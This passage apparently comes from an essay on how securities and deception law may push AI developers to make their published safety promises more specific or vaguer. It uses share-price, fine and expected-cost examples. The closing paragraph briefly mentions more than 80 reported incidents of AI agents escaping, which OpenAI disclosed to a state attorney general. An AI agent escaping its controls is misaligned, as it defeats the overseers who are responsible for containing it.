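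If a false claim about safety testing had kept Anthropic's shares 2% too high at $122, buyers of the 980 million shares in the listing would have overpaid about $2.44 each, or $2.4 billion in total. That is 2,400 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. But the investors would need an event study to prove the loss, and a 2% fall would be hard to distinguish from the daily swings of a newly listed share. They could probably sue successfully only after a serious accident or scandal had caused a large fall.

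In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million after the Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that, following a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX. The penalty concerned what Boeing had told investors, not the deaths of passengers and crew in the crashes.

Such plaintiffs would find it hard to build a case on a vague promise. Dario Amodei's listing-day promise to pace training, for example, would be very hard to prove false. Anthropic's statement that it waits 14 days before using a new model for research is more specific, and a single dated record could contradict it.

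### Why developers may promise less

A developer will publish a promise if the promise brings in more than the company expects to lose by falling short of it. Suppose a promise of continuous monitoring earns $20 million a year in extra profit, and there is a 5% chance each year that the monitoring fails and a state finds out. With a penalty of $88 million, the expected cost is $4.4 million a year, so the promise is worthwhile. With a penalty of $5 billion, the expected cost is $250 million, and the company would have to cut that 5% chance below 0.4% or stop making the promise.

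The public wants better monitoring, but rewording a promise is cheaper. A company can replace "we monitor" with "we aim to monitor", or promise to invest "significantly more" without giving a baseline, as OpenAI did after the attack. Anthropic had already turned its strictest measures into recommendations for the industry in February. Neither company cited fear of lawsuits, and Anthropic gave other reasons, so there is no proof yet that such fear has led either company to reword its promises.

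Enforcement can also make a promise more valuable, because buyers have more reason to believe a statement that could cost a company billions if it were false, much as they trust a product with a warranty. This should encourage specific promises about reliability and customers' own data, which buyers have shown they want. Promises that protect outsiders add just as much liability, but their extra credibility earns the company little. I therefore expect deception law to make promises to customers more specific and promises that protect outsiders vaguer, unless a statute fixes the wording.

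Avoiding safety promises gives a developer only limited legal protection. SB 53 and similar laws require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and a nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise. xAI had promised less than its rivals, but the advocacy groups sued its owner along with the others.

Bonta drew on OpenAI's own disclosures, and the count of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI's answers to his office. A developer that watches this case may keep a less thorough record of its agents' escapes, or describe them more narrowly when a regulator asks.
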